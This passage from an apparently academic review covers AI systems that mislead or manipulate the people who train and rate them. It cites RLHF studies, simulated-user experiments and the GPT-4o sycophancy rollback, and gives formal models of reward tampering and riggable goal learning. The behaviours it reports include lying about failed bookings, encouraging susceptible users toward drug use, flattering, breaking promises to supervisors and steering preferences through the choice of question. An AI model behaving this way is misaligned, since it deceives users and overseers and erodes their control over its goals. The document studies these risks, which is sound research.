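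| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

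Guessing at random between the two answers would be wrong half the time, so an error rate of 58.5 per cent is worse than guessing. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so better answers can't explain the rise. Carelessness can't explain it either, at least for the programs, because the students spent slightly longer on those written after training. When Wen and colleagues used correctness as the reward, accuracy improved and the model's wrong answers misled people far less often.

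Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found flaws in the training behind this apparently strong evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. They inspected the code and found that the model had seen only about the first tenth of each passage during training. They estimate that this was too little to determine the answer in 86 to 88 per cent of cases. The reward model had not seen the passage at all, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. When they reran the original training, the model answered with the same letter about 98 per cent of the time, whatever the question.

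Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model that reasoned step by step, and gave both it and the reward model the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they withheld the text again, accuracy stayed near chance, so the passages account for most of the gain. They attribute the original result, a rising reward with slipping accuracy, to the missing text. That seems too strong, because accuracy did not slip in their run without the full text. The other changes they made must have mattered too.

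They did not repeat the human evaluations, the experiments with the other reward model, or the programming task, where training had cut off the text of about a third of the problems. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, since real evaluators can't check everything either. That is a fair point about evaluators, but it doesn't explain why the model itself should see so little of the passage.

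The answer key still shows that these evaluators approved more wrong outputs after the model was trained. It is now uncertain how often normal training would have this effect. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead, and think this incentive is clearest when the feedback comes from users.

### Where outsiders judge the harm

A model usually knows nothing about the hired evaluator who will rate it, but it may know a lot about its user. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, played by other language models. They chose four settings in which they expected trouble:

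- Users asked for a booking, but the booking tool failed. They could not see the error, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.
- Users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- Users in a therapy-style chat described a temptation, such as drug use. The model learned to encourage them.
- Users asked political questions that revealed their opinions. The model learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion.

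The booking and smoking cases fit the definition of feedback tampering. In the booking case, a false belief raises the rating. In the smoking case, the user acts on the advice, the simulation gives him a pleasant experience, and he rates the rest of the conversation more highly. The researchers admit this is unrealistic. The therapy and political conversations ended after a single reply, and the users already wanted encouragement or agreement, so the model catered to their judgement without needing to change it.

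Someone who took the user's prior judgement as the baseline would therefore find nothing wrong with the therapy chats. The user wanted encouragement, got it and approved. The judgement that the replies were harmful comes from the researchers and a second language model that scored the replies for them. Few people would dispute that judgement when the subject is drug use or violence. Outside judges are less help with politics, where they disagree. But a model that agrees with everybody must contradict itself from one user to the next, and anyone can check this by comparing transcripts, without deciding what the users ought to think.

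Williams and colleagues' most worrying result came when they made the therapy setting more realistic by having only some users reward harmful encouragement, while the rest rewarded sound advice. Even when just 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while advising the others properly. It gave very different replies to two users who differed only in character, one described as easily convinced and the other as independent. This comparison shows that the description changed the advice, but an outside judge is still needed to decide whether the change was bad, because a good therapist also speaks differently to a dependent patient.

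The model trained with 2 per cent susceptible users scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language, so average scores did not reveal the problem. Using a language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data helped in some settings, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying about bookings and began to talk users out of travelling. The filtering model can check a claimed booking against the tool's error message, but it is harder to tell that asking whether the user really wants to travel in bad weather is harmful, because the question could be sensible advice.

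No real users took part, and the researchers decided in advance what ratings susceptible users would give. The study is good evidence of how training on such ratings would affect a model, but it doesn't show how common they are.

### Whose preference a model follows

A model that tries to do what its users want behaves the same as one that tries to satisfy its grader, as long as the users and the grader want the same thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two motives by changing what a model believed, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, an automated grader rewarded one style of code and users preferred another, while the other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. If each copy writes in the style its own grader supposedly rewards,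 the model is following the grader. Other versions of the experiment replaced the users with the company's leadership or with European law. As with Jakesch and colleagues' two opposed writing assistants, the comparison does not require knowing what an unaltered model would do.

The researchers applied this method to four stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the later stages followed the grader more, whichever party the documents set it against. On two of the four main tests, the increase was smaller and the evidence mixed. When the documents set users, leadership and the law against one another, the results changed much less across stages.

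They also tested honesty by having the model promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then giving it a task it could not finish without that tool. When its documents described leaders who want honesty and a grader that rewards finishing the task, an early stage of o3 broke the promise 40 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent when the preferences were reversed. For a late stage, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

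The late stage had broken promises about as often before reading any documents, so the documents did not teach it to do so. Learning that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour. Both sets of documents made the early stage break fewer promises, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty. The difference between the copies is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three other models, one trained to please the grader, one the leadership and one users. It correctly identified the first two, but the model trained to please users seemed to lean slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. The researchers think they trained that model poorly. If the method is biased towards graders, it would exaggerate how far o3 favours them, though a constant bias would not make that preference appear to rise during training.

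The researchers in this experiment made up both the grader's preference and the user's, so they can tell the two apart. This is harder with the clinic's overseer, because her rating both scores the assistant and is the main evidence of what she wants. If she forms her preference while rating, there may be no separate preference for the assistant to follow or ignore. The experiment also involved graders of code, and did not test whether the model would try to change what a grader rewards.

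### An update that users liked

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025, and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a further reward signal. It believes that this change, together with others involving memory and fresher data, weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI calls this an early assessment, and its account gives no figures separating the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

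Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update based on the users' response, and later said this was the wrong decision.

Its verdict rests on OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave and discourages sycophancy. A written rule is a fairly good standard here because the update's popularity could not change it. But the rule describes what OpenAI wants from its models, so it can't show that the users who liked the new replies were mistaken about their own preferences.

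A standard based on users' own judgement would have to use judgements made at a different time. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said it planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would probably detect flattery that people tire of, but it would not detect the problem in Carroll and colleagues' example, where Alice stays satisfied because the assistant soothes her until she is content to eat badly.

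### Approval and regret

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they had language models classify the conversations. They count a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not true to her own values, or her actions go against those values. Researchers can check beliefs against facts, but the other two criteria depend on the person's values. By values they mean lasting principles, not passing preferences, and a transcript rarely reveals a person's lasting principles.

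The researchers therefore mainly measured disempowerment *potential*, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to disempowerment. For example, Claude might confirm a delusion, or a user might leave all her moral judgements to it. Anthropic reports severe potential for distorted beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for distorted value judgements in about 1 in 2,100, and for distorted actions in about 1 in 6,000. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind.

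These rates are rough. The classifier came within one level of a human's label more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale had only four levels: none, mild, moderate and severe. A classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every label except "severe".

Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions got a thumbs-up more often than average in all three categories. Ratings were below average when the transcript contained signs that users had actually judged or acted against their own values, but users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings.

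Anthropic describes the low ratings as a reversal of the earlier pattern. The study compared different conversations and did not ask the same people twice, so it does not show that people approved of the AI's advice, acted on it and then regretted it. Sharma and colleagues explain the low ratings by noting that the signs that someone had acted against their own values often included expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me", and that people who write that are unlikely to give a thumbs-up.

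Higher ratings affect later models only if developers train on them, directly or through a reward model. The researchers tested one such reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 replies to each and had the reward model pick the best. Its picks were disempowering about as often as replies chosen without it, so it neither worsened nor corrected the problem. The test does not show what would happen if a developer trained directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as OpenAI partly did.

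Later regret depends on how things turn out, which weakens it as a standard, though it has the appeal of coming from the person herself. If a user sends her partner an AI-written message and the partner leaves, she may well decide that the words were not hers. If the same message had saved the relationship, she would have had little reason to think about whose words they were. The study could also detect regret only if the user came back to the same conversation and expressed it.

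Regret is least useful as evidence of distortion when the influence has worked completely. Most users who had adopted conspiracy theories with the AI's encouragement kept believing them, so the error can be detected only by checking those beliefs against the facts. For value judgements, there may be neither facts nor regret to go by. In the December sample, the researchers found signs of actual distortion of beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of actions in 0.018 per cent. They found no cases for value judgements, but warn that this doesn't mean there were none.

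Users typically asked Claude for a verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and Claude gave one. Sharma and colleagues rate this as riskier than helping a user work out her own values. They can judge this from how the conversation went, without knowing what she would have concluded by herself. But a person who asks for a frank opinion about a quarrel may want just that, and the researchers acknowledge that the high ratings could reflect a lasting human desire to defer.

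## Mathematical models of learning a goal from people who can be influenced

Researchers who study trained models look for influence after training has produced it. Researchers can also ask before training whether an AI system would gain anything by influencing the people who teach it, and try to design one that would not. The mathematical work on this question is about the system's incentives, so its results hold however capable the system becomes. But most of the proposed designs assume that people have a goal for the system to learn.

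### Incentives in a causal diagram

In a causal influence diagram, a square stands for an agent's decision, a diamond for the reward it tries to maximise, and a circle for anything else that matters. An arrow means that one thing can affect another. Everitt and colleagues use these diagrams to find when an agent could gain from feedback tampering. They distinguish the *intended* reward function, which scores outcomes by what the user really wants, from the *implemented* one, which produces the rewards the agent gets and changes as the user gives feedback. In the clinic, the implemented function is the reward model that developers train on the overseer's ratings.

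Cut down to a single step, their diagram has three chains:

- **Action → state of the world → reward.** The assistant drafts a safer plan, more records survive the move, and its reward rises.
- **Action → implemented reward function → reward.** The assistant describes its plan flatteringly, the overseer rates such plans higher, the developers update the reward model, and the same plan earns more.
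- **Intended reward function → implemented reward function → reward.** The overseer's real aims affect her ratings, and her ratings affect the reward.

An agent can have an incentive to influence something only if a chain of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to its reward. The second chain passes through the reward function, so the agent may have an incentive to tamper with it. An arrow means only that an effect is possible, so diagrams of this kind can rule out an incentive but cannot prove that one exists. There is also no arrow from the agent's action to the intended reward function, so in this model nothing the agent does changes the overseer's real aims.

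Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy world in which an agent should bring diamonds to a goal area. Its reward function initially favours rocks by mistake. The user corrects the mistake if the agent walks past, but the agent can also step on two tiles that switch the values of rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. An ordinary reward-maximising agent does best by setting both values to +1 and collecting everything.

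Shortening the chains helps with some tampering. *MONA* (2025) uses the same criterion to show that, under its training method, an agent choosing an action has no incentive to influence later states or rewards. The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval for its current action. The clinic's assistant raised this kind of approval when it explained its plan.

### Three ways to remove the incentive

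An agent could judge all future outcomes by the reward function it has now, so that it gains nothing by changing the function later. But a new function would also change how it acts later, and an agent that takes this into account has a reason to protect its current function. In the toy world, such an agent avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. An agent that plans as though it will always follow its current function neither seeks nor avoids corrections, and it ends up collecting diamonds.

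This result requires the reward function to be private, meaning that it affects the world only through what the agent does. Human judgement is rarely private. If the assistant wins the overseer over, she may also give the project more staff. An agent whose only goal is to move the records would have an incentive to win her over, even if her higher ratings didn't increase its reward.

In *direct learning*, the agent tries to maximise the intended reward function and treats feedback as evidence about it. Corrupting the feedback would then be pointless, just as heating a thermometer with a match would not help someone learn the temperature of a room. The agent gains only by making feedback more informative. This is usually welcome, but Everitt and colleagues warn that the agent might interrogate the user by force. The designer must also specify how likely a person with each possible goal is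 to give each kind of feedback, because the agent never observes the intended goal and so cannot learn this from experience. If the designer assumes that people usually choose what serves their goals, the assumption will fail for feedback that the agent has tampered with.

Everitt and colleagues' third remedy is counterfactual, a form of the no-AI baseline. The agent maximises the reward function it predicts the user would have arrived at under a fixed, harmless policy. The designer no longer has to specify how goals produce feedback, provided the agent can learn how the user's updates come about. But the agent may ignore real corrections. Suppose a trial run in the clinic reveals that the new database garbles allergy records, and the overseer lowers her rating. If the harmless policy included no trial run, she would never have found the fault, so the agent has no reason to act on the lower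 rating.

Everitt and colleagues analyse only the learning of a fixed, intended task. Direct learning depends on there being such a task more than the counterfactual method does, because it treats feedback as evidence of an intended goal.

### Asking a parent about a career

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define these ideas more exactly. They study an agent that learns its goal while it is already acting on it. The complete record of its actions and observations is a history, h. A learning process is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible goal, R, once the history is complete:

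P(R | h)

The agent's actions are part of h, so they can affect which goal it ends up with.

In the main example, a child who is unsure whether to become a banker or a doctor asks one parent and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking is the easier goal and gives a reward of 10, while medicine gives 1. The child follows the same rule in every version of the example, but the rule's properties depend on what the child expects the parents to say.

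| What the child expects | Average goal after asking the mother | Average goal after asking the father | Type of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, with probability 1/2 on banker and 1/2 on doctor | Half banker, half doctor | Half banker, half doctor | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers have probability 1/4 | Half banker, half doctor | Half banker, half doctor | Unriggable but influenceable |
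| The mother will certainly say banker and the father doctor | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

A process is *uninfluenceable* if the goal depends only on which world the agent is in, and the history merely helps the agent find out. If w stands for a possible world, the condition is

P(R | h) = the sum over all w of P(R | w) × P(w | h)

The agent's actions do not appear in P(R | w), and P(w | h) is ordinary learning from evidence. When the parents agree, there are two possible worlds, one for each career, and the agent can learn which one the child lives in by asking either parent. The expected reward is 5.5 whichever parent it asks.

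A process is *unriggable* if the agent's actions cannot change the average goal it expects to end up with. When all four combinations of the parents' answers are equally likely, each parent will say banker half the time, so the child cannot change the average by choosing whom to ask. But the answer does not reveal a fact that was settled beforehand. If the mother would say banker and the father doctor, asking the mother would make the child certain that banking is the right goal, and asking the father would make the child equally certain of medicine. No single goal in that world could make both conclusions correct.

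When the child knows that the parents disagree, asking the mother gives 10 and asking the father gives 1. The child has nothing to learn from either of them and chooses a career by choosing whom to ask. This can lead to a pointless loss. If asking the mother lowers the score by 1 point under either goal, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 1. Yet whether the goal is to be a banker or a doctor, asking the father would have scored 1 point more. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes such a sacrifice.

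Unriggable processes have a different weakness, which Armstrong and colleagues illustrate with chess. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and its goal is to win with that colour. Before the toss, the agent can choose to swap the goals but not the colours, so that it will want black to win if it plays white, and white to win if it plays black. The probability that its goal is a win for white stays at one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will choose the swap, because losing on purpose is far easier than winning.

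Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the set of possible worlds is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average goal after every history. In the second version of the career example, the substitute goal in the world where both parents say banker is 1.5 times the banker goal minus 0.5 times the doctor goal. In the worlds where they disagree, it is half of each. A child who hears the mother say banker doesn't know whether the father would say banker or doctor, and the average of the goals in those two worlds is exactly the banker goal, as before.

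The theorem provides less safety than it might seem to. Nobody in the example wants the doctor goal to count negatively, and the substitute leads to the same behaviour as the original. The chess player would still lose on purpose, though one could now describe it as pursuing a strange goal that it had never influenced.

### Choosing the default

The counterfactual method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate it with a goal written in an envelope. An agent that must follow the goal someone wrote there an hour ago cannot influence that goal. If it must follow whatever the envelope will contain an hour from now, it can write the goal itself. Under the counterfactual method, it must follow what the envelope would have contained in an hour if the agent had never been switched on. It can still write in the envelope, but it gains nothing from this.

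More formally, the designer picks a default policy. For each possible world, the designer works out which histories this policy would produce and which goals the original learning process would assign to those histories. The average of these goals, weighted by their probabilities, becomes the goal for that world, whatever the agent actually does.

Armstrong and colleagues tested this on a small grid. The agent starts one step from the father, a pile of money, and a stethoscope, and two steps from the mother. Each step carries a penalty of 0.1. The default policy is to walk to the mother, so the counterfactual agent's goal is whatever she would say. The other agent goes by what the first parent it visits says, and gives each career a probability of one half if it visits neither.

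| Expected answers | Ordinary agent | Reward by its own reckoning | Reward by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Avoids both parents and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father because he is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

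The ordinary agent does worse every time when judged by the mother's answer. Where both parents would say doctor, it already knows this but avoids hearing it, because a 50% chance of 10 is better than a certain 1. But the mother's answer counts as correct only because Armstrong and colleagues made visiting her the default. If they had chosen the father, the ordinary agent in the last row would have followed the correct goal every time without behaving any differently. The counterfactual method therefore takes the choice of goal away from the agent and gives part of it to whoever picks the default.

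Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, treat the counterfactual method as one case of a more general design. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. A person's political beliefs might be an example. They train the agent to count only the effects of its actions that do not pass through the delicate part. To calculate these effects, the designer has to specify how the delicate part would have developed by default. The default could be its development under a trusted policy, its usual pattern of change, or no change.

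Removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. In a simulation of a news recommender, Farquhar and colleagues assumed that users become more interested in whatever topics they see. All three kinds of default slowed the drift in users' preferences, but even random recommendations caused some drift. Constructed preferences seem similarly unstable, since a question can help shape the answer even if nobody intended it to.

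### Picking the goal by picking the question

The models so far barely cover preferences that people construct when asked. The following application uses definitions from Armstrong and colleagues, but the application itself is not theirs. It replaces the two parents with two ways of questioning one person.

Suppose an AI agent has to find out which of two bets a client wants and obtain it for her. It can ask her to choose between them, or ask for the lowest price at which she would sell each. The agent's goal becomes whichever bet she chooses or prices higher. Like many people in experiments on preference reversal, she would choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the long shot, and the agent knows this. The long shot is easy to obtain and the safer bet is hard to obtain, so the agent gets a reward of 10 if its goal is the long shot and 1 if its goal is the safer bet.

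This is the same as the case of the parents who certainly disagree. Asking for a choice yields a reward of 1 and asking for prices yields 10, so the agent asks for prices. It doesn't lie, argue or apply pressure, and a transcript would show only a reasonable question and an honest answer. If the safer bet were easier to obtain, the agent would ask her to choose, and the transcript would look just as innocent.

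The agent can rig its goal without knowing how a particular client will answer. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, 42.5 per cent of answers showed the same reversal as hers and 3.1 per cent showed the opposite one. With a client who answers like those students, asking for prices makes the long shot 39.4 percentage points more likely to become the goal, which raises expected reward by about 3.5 points (0.394 × 9). The agent gains because one kind of reversal is more common than the other. If both were equally common, the average goal would be the same for both questions and the process would be unriggable.

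*Optimisation in manipulating humans*, a short post on controlling AI, suggests testing for this kind of steering by rescaling the possible goals so that different ones become easy to score highly on, then checking whether the AI pushes people in a different direction. The client's agent would fail this test, because swapping the 10 and the 1 changes its question. But the post also notes that the test could miss an AI that turns people into yes-men who agree to anything it suggests, because the AI would have a reason to do so under a wide range of goals.

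Some systems already choose their own questions. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a robot learns how to carry a mug by asking people to compare possible movements. It adapts each question to their earlier answers and, in some conditions, adds an explanation to guide the response. This is meant to recover the reward function more accurately, and the researchers can check whether it does because they told participants what the robot should do. Letting a learner choose its questions can therefore be harmless, but it becomes a problem when the learner gains more from one answer than another and nobody has an independent record of the goal.

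The counterfactual method would stop the client's agent from rigging its goal, but the designer would have to choose a default. The goal is the safer bet if the default is to ask for a choice, and the long shot if the default is to ask for prices. Leaving the agent switched off as the default may not help, because the envelope would have stayed empty if the client would never have thought about the bets without being asked.

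### The whole pattern of answers as a baseline

One can reply that the client does have a baseline, but that it is a pattern of responses and not a single ranking. Before the agent asks anything, she is already disposed to pick the safer bet if asked to choose, and to put a higher price on the long shot if asked to price both. The agent did not create these dispositions, even though the client's preference may not exist until she answers.

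This reply fits the definition of an uninfluenceable process well. Each possible pattern of answers is a possible world, and the designer decides in advance which goal goes with each. For a client who would choose one bet but price the other higher, the rule might be to follow her choice. The agent then gains nothing by asking for prices, since it already knows what she would choose. The rule could instead be to follow her prices or to ask for further instructions. The process is uninfluenceable under every such rule, so this property can't determine which rule is right.

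A compromise between the two answers is not neutral either. It favours whichever goal the agent can score higher on, unless someone first decides how to put the two goals on a common scale. Suppose the designer gives each answer half the weight, and each bet is worth nothing under the goal that favours the other. Obtaining the long shot is then worth 5 to the agent and obtaining the safer bet is worth 0.5, so the agent obtains the long shot. It would switch to the safer bet only if her choice had more than 10/11 of the weight.

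The reply is most useful for distinguishing asking about preferences from altering them. Suppose the agent falsely tells the client that the seller of the safer bet never pays out. She would now choose the long shot as well as price it higher, so one of the two entries in her pattern has changed. This is clearly tampering, even if she had no complete ranking beforehand. An agent that only picks which question to ask leaves both entries unchanged. It errs by presenting one entry as the whole pattern. Developers could correct this by recording how the agent asked and what the client would have said if asked the other way, which they could estimate from similar clients who were asked that way.

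This distinction breaks down if answering one question changes the answer to the next. Kanwal and Tran cite research suggesting that choices change later preferences mostly when initial preferences are weak or uncertain, which is also when one would expect construction to matter most. They also mention models in which the order of questions affects the answers, as the order of measurements can affect results in quantum physics. The client might want to seem consistent, so she may choose the long shot if she has already priced it higher, or price the safer bet higher if she has already chosen it.

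A cautious designer might try to prevent rigging by requiring both answers to agree before the agent adopts a goal. With this client, the agent can still rig the goal through the order of its questions. If it asks for prices first and a choice second, both answers favour the long shot, whereas the reverse order produces two answers in favour of the safer bet. Because the answers agree, the rigged goal also looks better supported.

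One can enlarge the pattern to include the order of the questions. With two questions, each asked at most once, it needs four entries, for the answer to each question when it comes first and when it comes second. With five questions it needs 325, one for every possible sequence. Nobody can observe them all in one person, because once she has answered the price question first, it is too late to find out what she would have chosen before thinking about prices. The enlarged pattern may still be a fact, but developers could only estimate it from other people's answers.

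Mathematically, the pattern could also include what the client would say after an hour of flattery, a false warning or a threat. The proof of the partial converse uses worlds of this kind, which specify an observation for every sequence of actions. But if the pattern covers everything the agent could do, nothing the agent does can alter it. Lying to the client would only reveal what she had always been disposed to say after that lie. To distinguish asking from altering, someone has to decide which events count as asking, because the pattern doesn't determine that.

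### Separating goals from mistakes

Perhaps a designer could learn from the client's behaviour which of her answers to follow. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour cannot settle this without further assumptions. They describe a person by two things, a reward function R for what she wants and a planner p for how she turns wants into actions, including all her biases. Her behaviour is p(R). Many different pairs produce the same behaviour, and the client's answers fit at least these:

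- She wants the safer bet and prices the long shot too high.
- She wants the long shot and chooses badly.
- She wants to choose the safer bet and also to put a higher price on the long shot, and makes no mistakes.
- She wants the opposite of everything she does and always gets it wrong.
- She wants nothing, and her planner produces these answers regardless.

All five predict the same answers to both questions, no matter how often or in what order the agent asks them. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so this difficulty does not come from having too little data.

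Preferring the simplest theory that fits the data, as scientists often do, favours the wrong kind of theory here. The last three explanations need little more than a description of the behaviour. A sensible explanation must also specify the strength of each bias, such as how far an arbitrary number moves the price of chocolate compared with the price of wine. Any sensible explanation also has a counterpart of about the same complexity that reverses both the goal and the planner, so that the person wants the opposite and fails at it perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann prove these results for programming languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. They argue only informally that sensible explanations are more complex than the absurd ones, and call this a conjecture.

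People nevertheless judge one another's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour, which they cannot have learned from observation alone. For example, to call the high price for a long shot a mistake, we have to assume that a person's wants are consistent and that the answer that conflicts with the others is the wrong one. These assumptions are plausible for bets, but less so for a person torn between saving lives and saving money.

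An observer can infer more with stronger assumptions. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider a person who acts badly at first but improves with practice. They prove that an observer can learn her goal in some settings, and that no such guarantee is possible in others. Like Plott's hypothesis about markets, their model assumes that the person has one underlying goal throughout. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues make the same assumption when they reword the question in their driving game. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, they aim to change the planner without changing the reward function.

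The same difficulty affects attempts to define manipulation with these models. Armstrong and Mindermann say that an AI overrides a person's reward function if it puts her in a situation where her behaviour serves that function badly. This definition could distinguish an informative advertisement from a manipulative one, but only after someone has decided what the person's reward function is. They also admit that the definition has "no natural zero or default". An AI that leaves a person with her ordinary biases, when it could have made her perfectly rational, also counts as overriding her reward function.

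Examining a person's decision procedure might provide evidence that her behaviour does not. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob and deciding to call his bet. She may want his money, or she may want to flatter him by losing. If her decision procedure estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half, she wants the money. If it estimates her chance from Bob's confidence and calls when it is below one half, she wants to flatter him. An observer would still need to know which parts of the procedure represent the cards and which represent Bob, and nobody can yet read that from a human brain. If the preference is constructed, there may also be less to find. The procedure that produces the client's price might take the word "price" as an input, and contain no ranking of the two bets that an observer could read without that input.

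## Measuring influence against what would have happened without the AI

Armstrong and Mindermann had difficulty because they wanted to separate what a person wants from the mistakes she makes. We can avoid that problem by asking only how her preferences would have developed if the AI had done nothing. Any difference from how they actually developed is then the AI's influence, whether or not either set of preferences is her true one. This extends the no-AI baseline over time, and Carroll and colleagues have worked it out in the most detail.

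### A model in which preferences change

AI researchers usually model an agent's choices as a Markov decision process. The agent observes the state of the world, takes an action that may change that state, and gets a reward from one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues replace the fixed function with one that can change, and call the result a Dynamic Reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. It has five parts, M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩:

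- S is the set of states of the world outside the person.
- Θ is the set of *cognitive states* the person can be in, each written θ.
- A is the set of actions the AI can take.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a moves the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′.
- R_θ is a family of reward functions, one for each cognitive state.

A cognitive state includes anything in the person that affects how she evaluates the AI's actions, such as her beliefs, mood and values. The term is broad because current methods of learning from feedback can't tell these apart. Each reward function also covers actions the AI might take while the person is in a different state, much as a sober person can have views about what her friends should do when she is drunk.

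If one policy is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach, the AI should presumably follow it. If no policy is, Carroll and colleagues call the situation *normatively ambiguous*.

To define influence, they introduce a do-nothing policy, π_noop, under which the AI takes no action at any step. The person's cognitive states then follow some path, with some probability for each possible path. A policy π influences her if it changes those probabilities over the H steps of the interaction:

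P(θ_0, …, θ_{H−1} | π) ≠ P(θ_0, …, θ_{H−1} | π_noop)

An objective gives the AI an incentive to influence her if every optimal policy for that objective does so. The definition includes accidental influence, and it doesn't treat influence as bad, since a good maths tutor also influences her pupils.

### When influence starts to pay

In the main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a believer, and doing nothing leaves him in his natural state or returns him to it. In his natural state, Bob scores each exposure at −100 and each step without one at +10. As a believer, he scores them at +100 and −100. The figures for doing nothing come from a second example that Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical. The situation is normatively ambiguous because Bob wants to see this material only when he is a believer.

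Suppose the AI maximises *real-time reward*, the total of the scores Bob gives each step at the time.

| Steps | Do nothing throughout | Influence throughout | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | Do nothing |
| 2 | 10 + 10 = 20 | −100 + 100 = 0 | Do nothing |
| 3 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Influence |

Mixing the two actions is never optimal. With three or more steps, the AI turns Bob into a believer because his later enthusiasm outweighs his initial objection. A table in the paper's appendix lists the threshold as two steps, but the main text and these payoffs both give three.

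Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases in which a preference change cannot be undone. If the AI can get a higher average real-time reward after the change than it could ever get without it, influence becomes optimal once the horizon is long enough.

A shorter horizon would protect Bob, but it encourages other kinds of influence. Clickbait gets a click immediately but reduces the user's trust later, so a recommender that optimizes one step ahead will show it, while one that optimizes further ahead may not. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

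Real-time reward can even favour influence that the person opposes in every state. Suppose that in one state she scores doing nothing at 5 and being influenced at 0, and in the other she scores them at 25 and 20. She prefers that the AI do nothing in both states, but if it does nothing for two steps it earns 5 + 5 = 10, while if it influences her and then does nothing it earns 0 + 25 = 25. The second state could be a generous mood in which she scores everything 20 points higher. An assistant that cheers up its overseer before she fills in a rating form would gain in the same way, though it would gain much less if she compared two outputs, because the mood would raise her opinion of both.

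### Eight answers to whose judgement counts

In a normatively ambiguous situation, somebody has to decide which cognitive state's judgement counts at each step. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for this. The table applies them to Bob, who starts in his natural state with three steps left, and to Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he does nothing about it. The AI could motivate him, but he would then hate the life he had wanted. Where several policies tie, the table gives the one the researchers consider least desirable.

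| Objective | Whose judgement scores each step | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at that step | Influence | Leave alone |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Influence | Influence until the last step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Leave alone | Influence |
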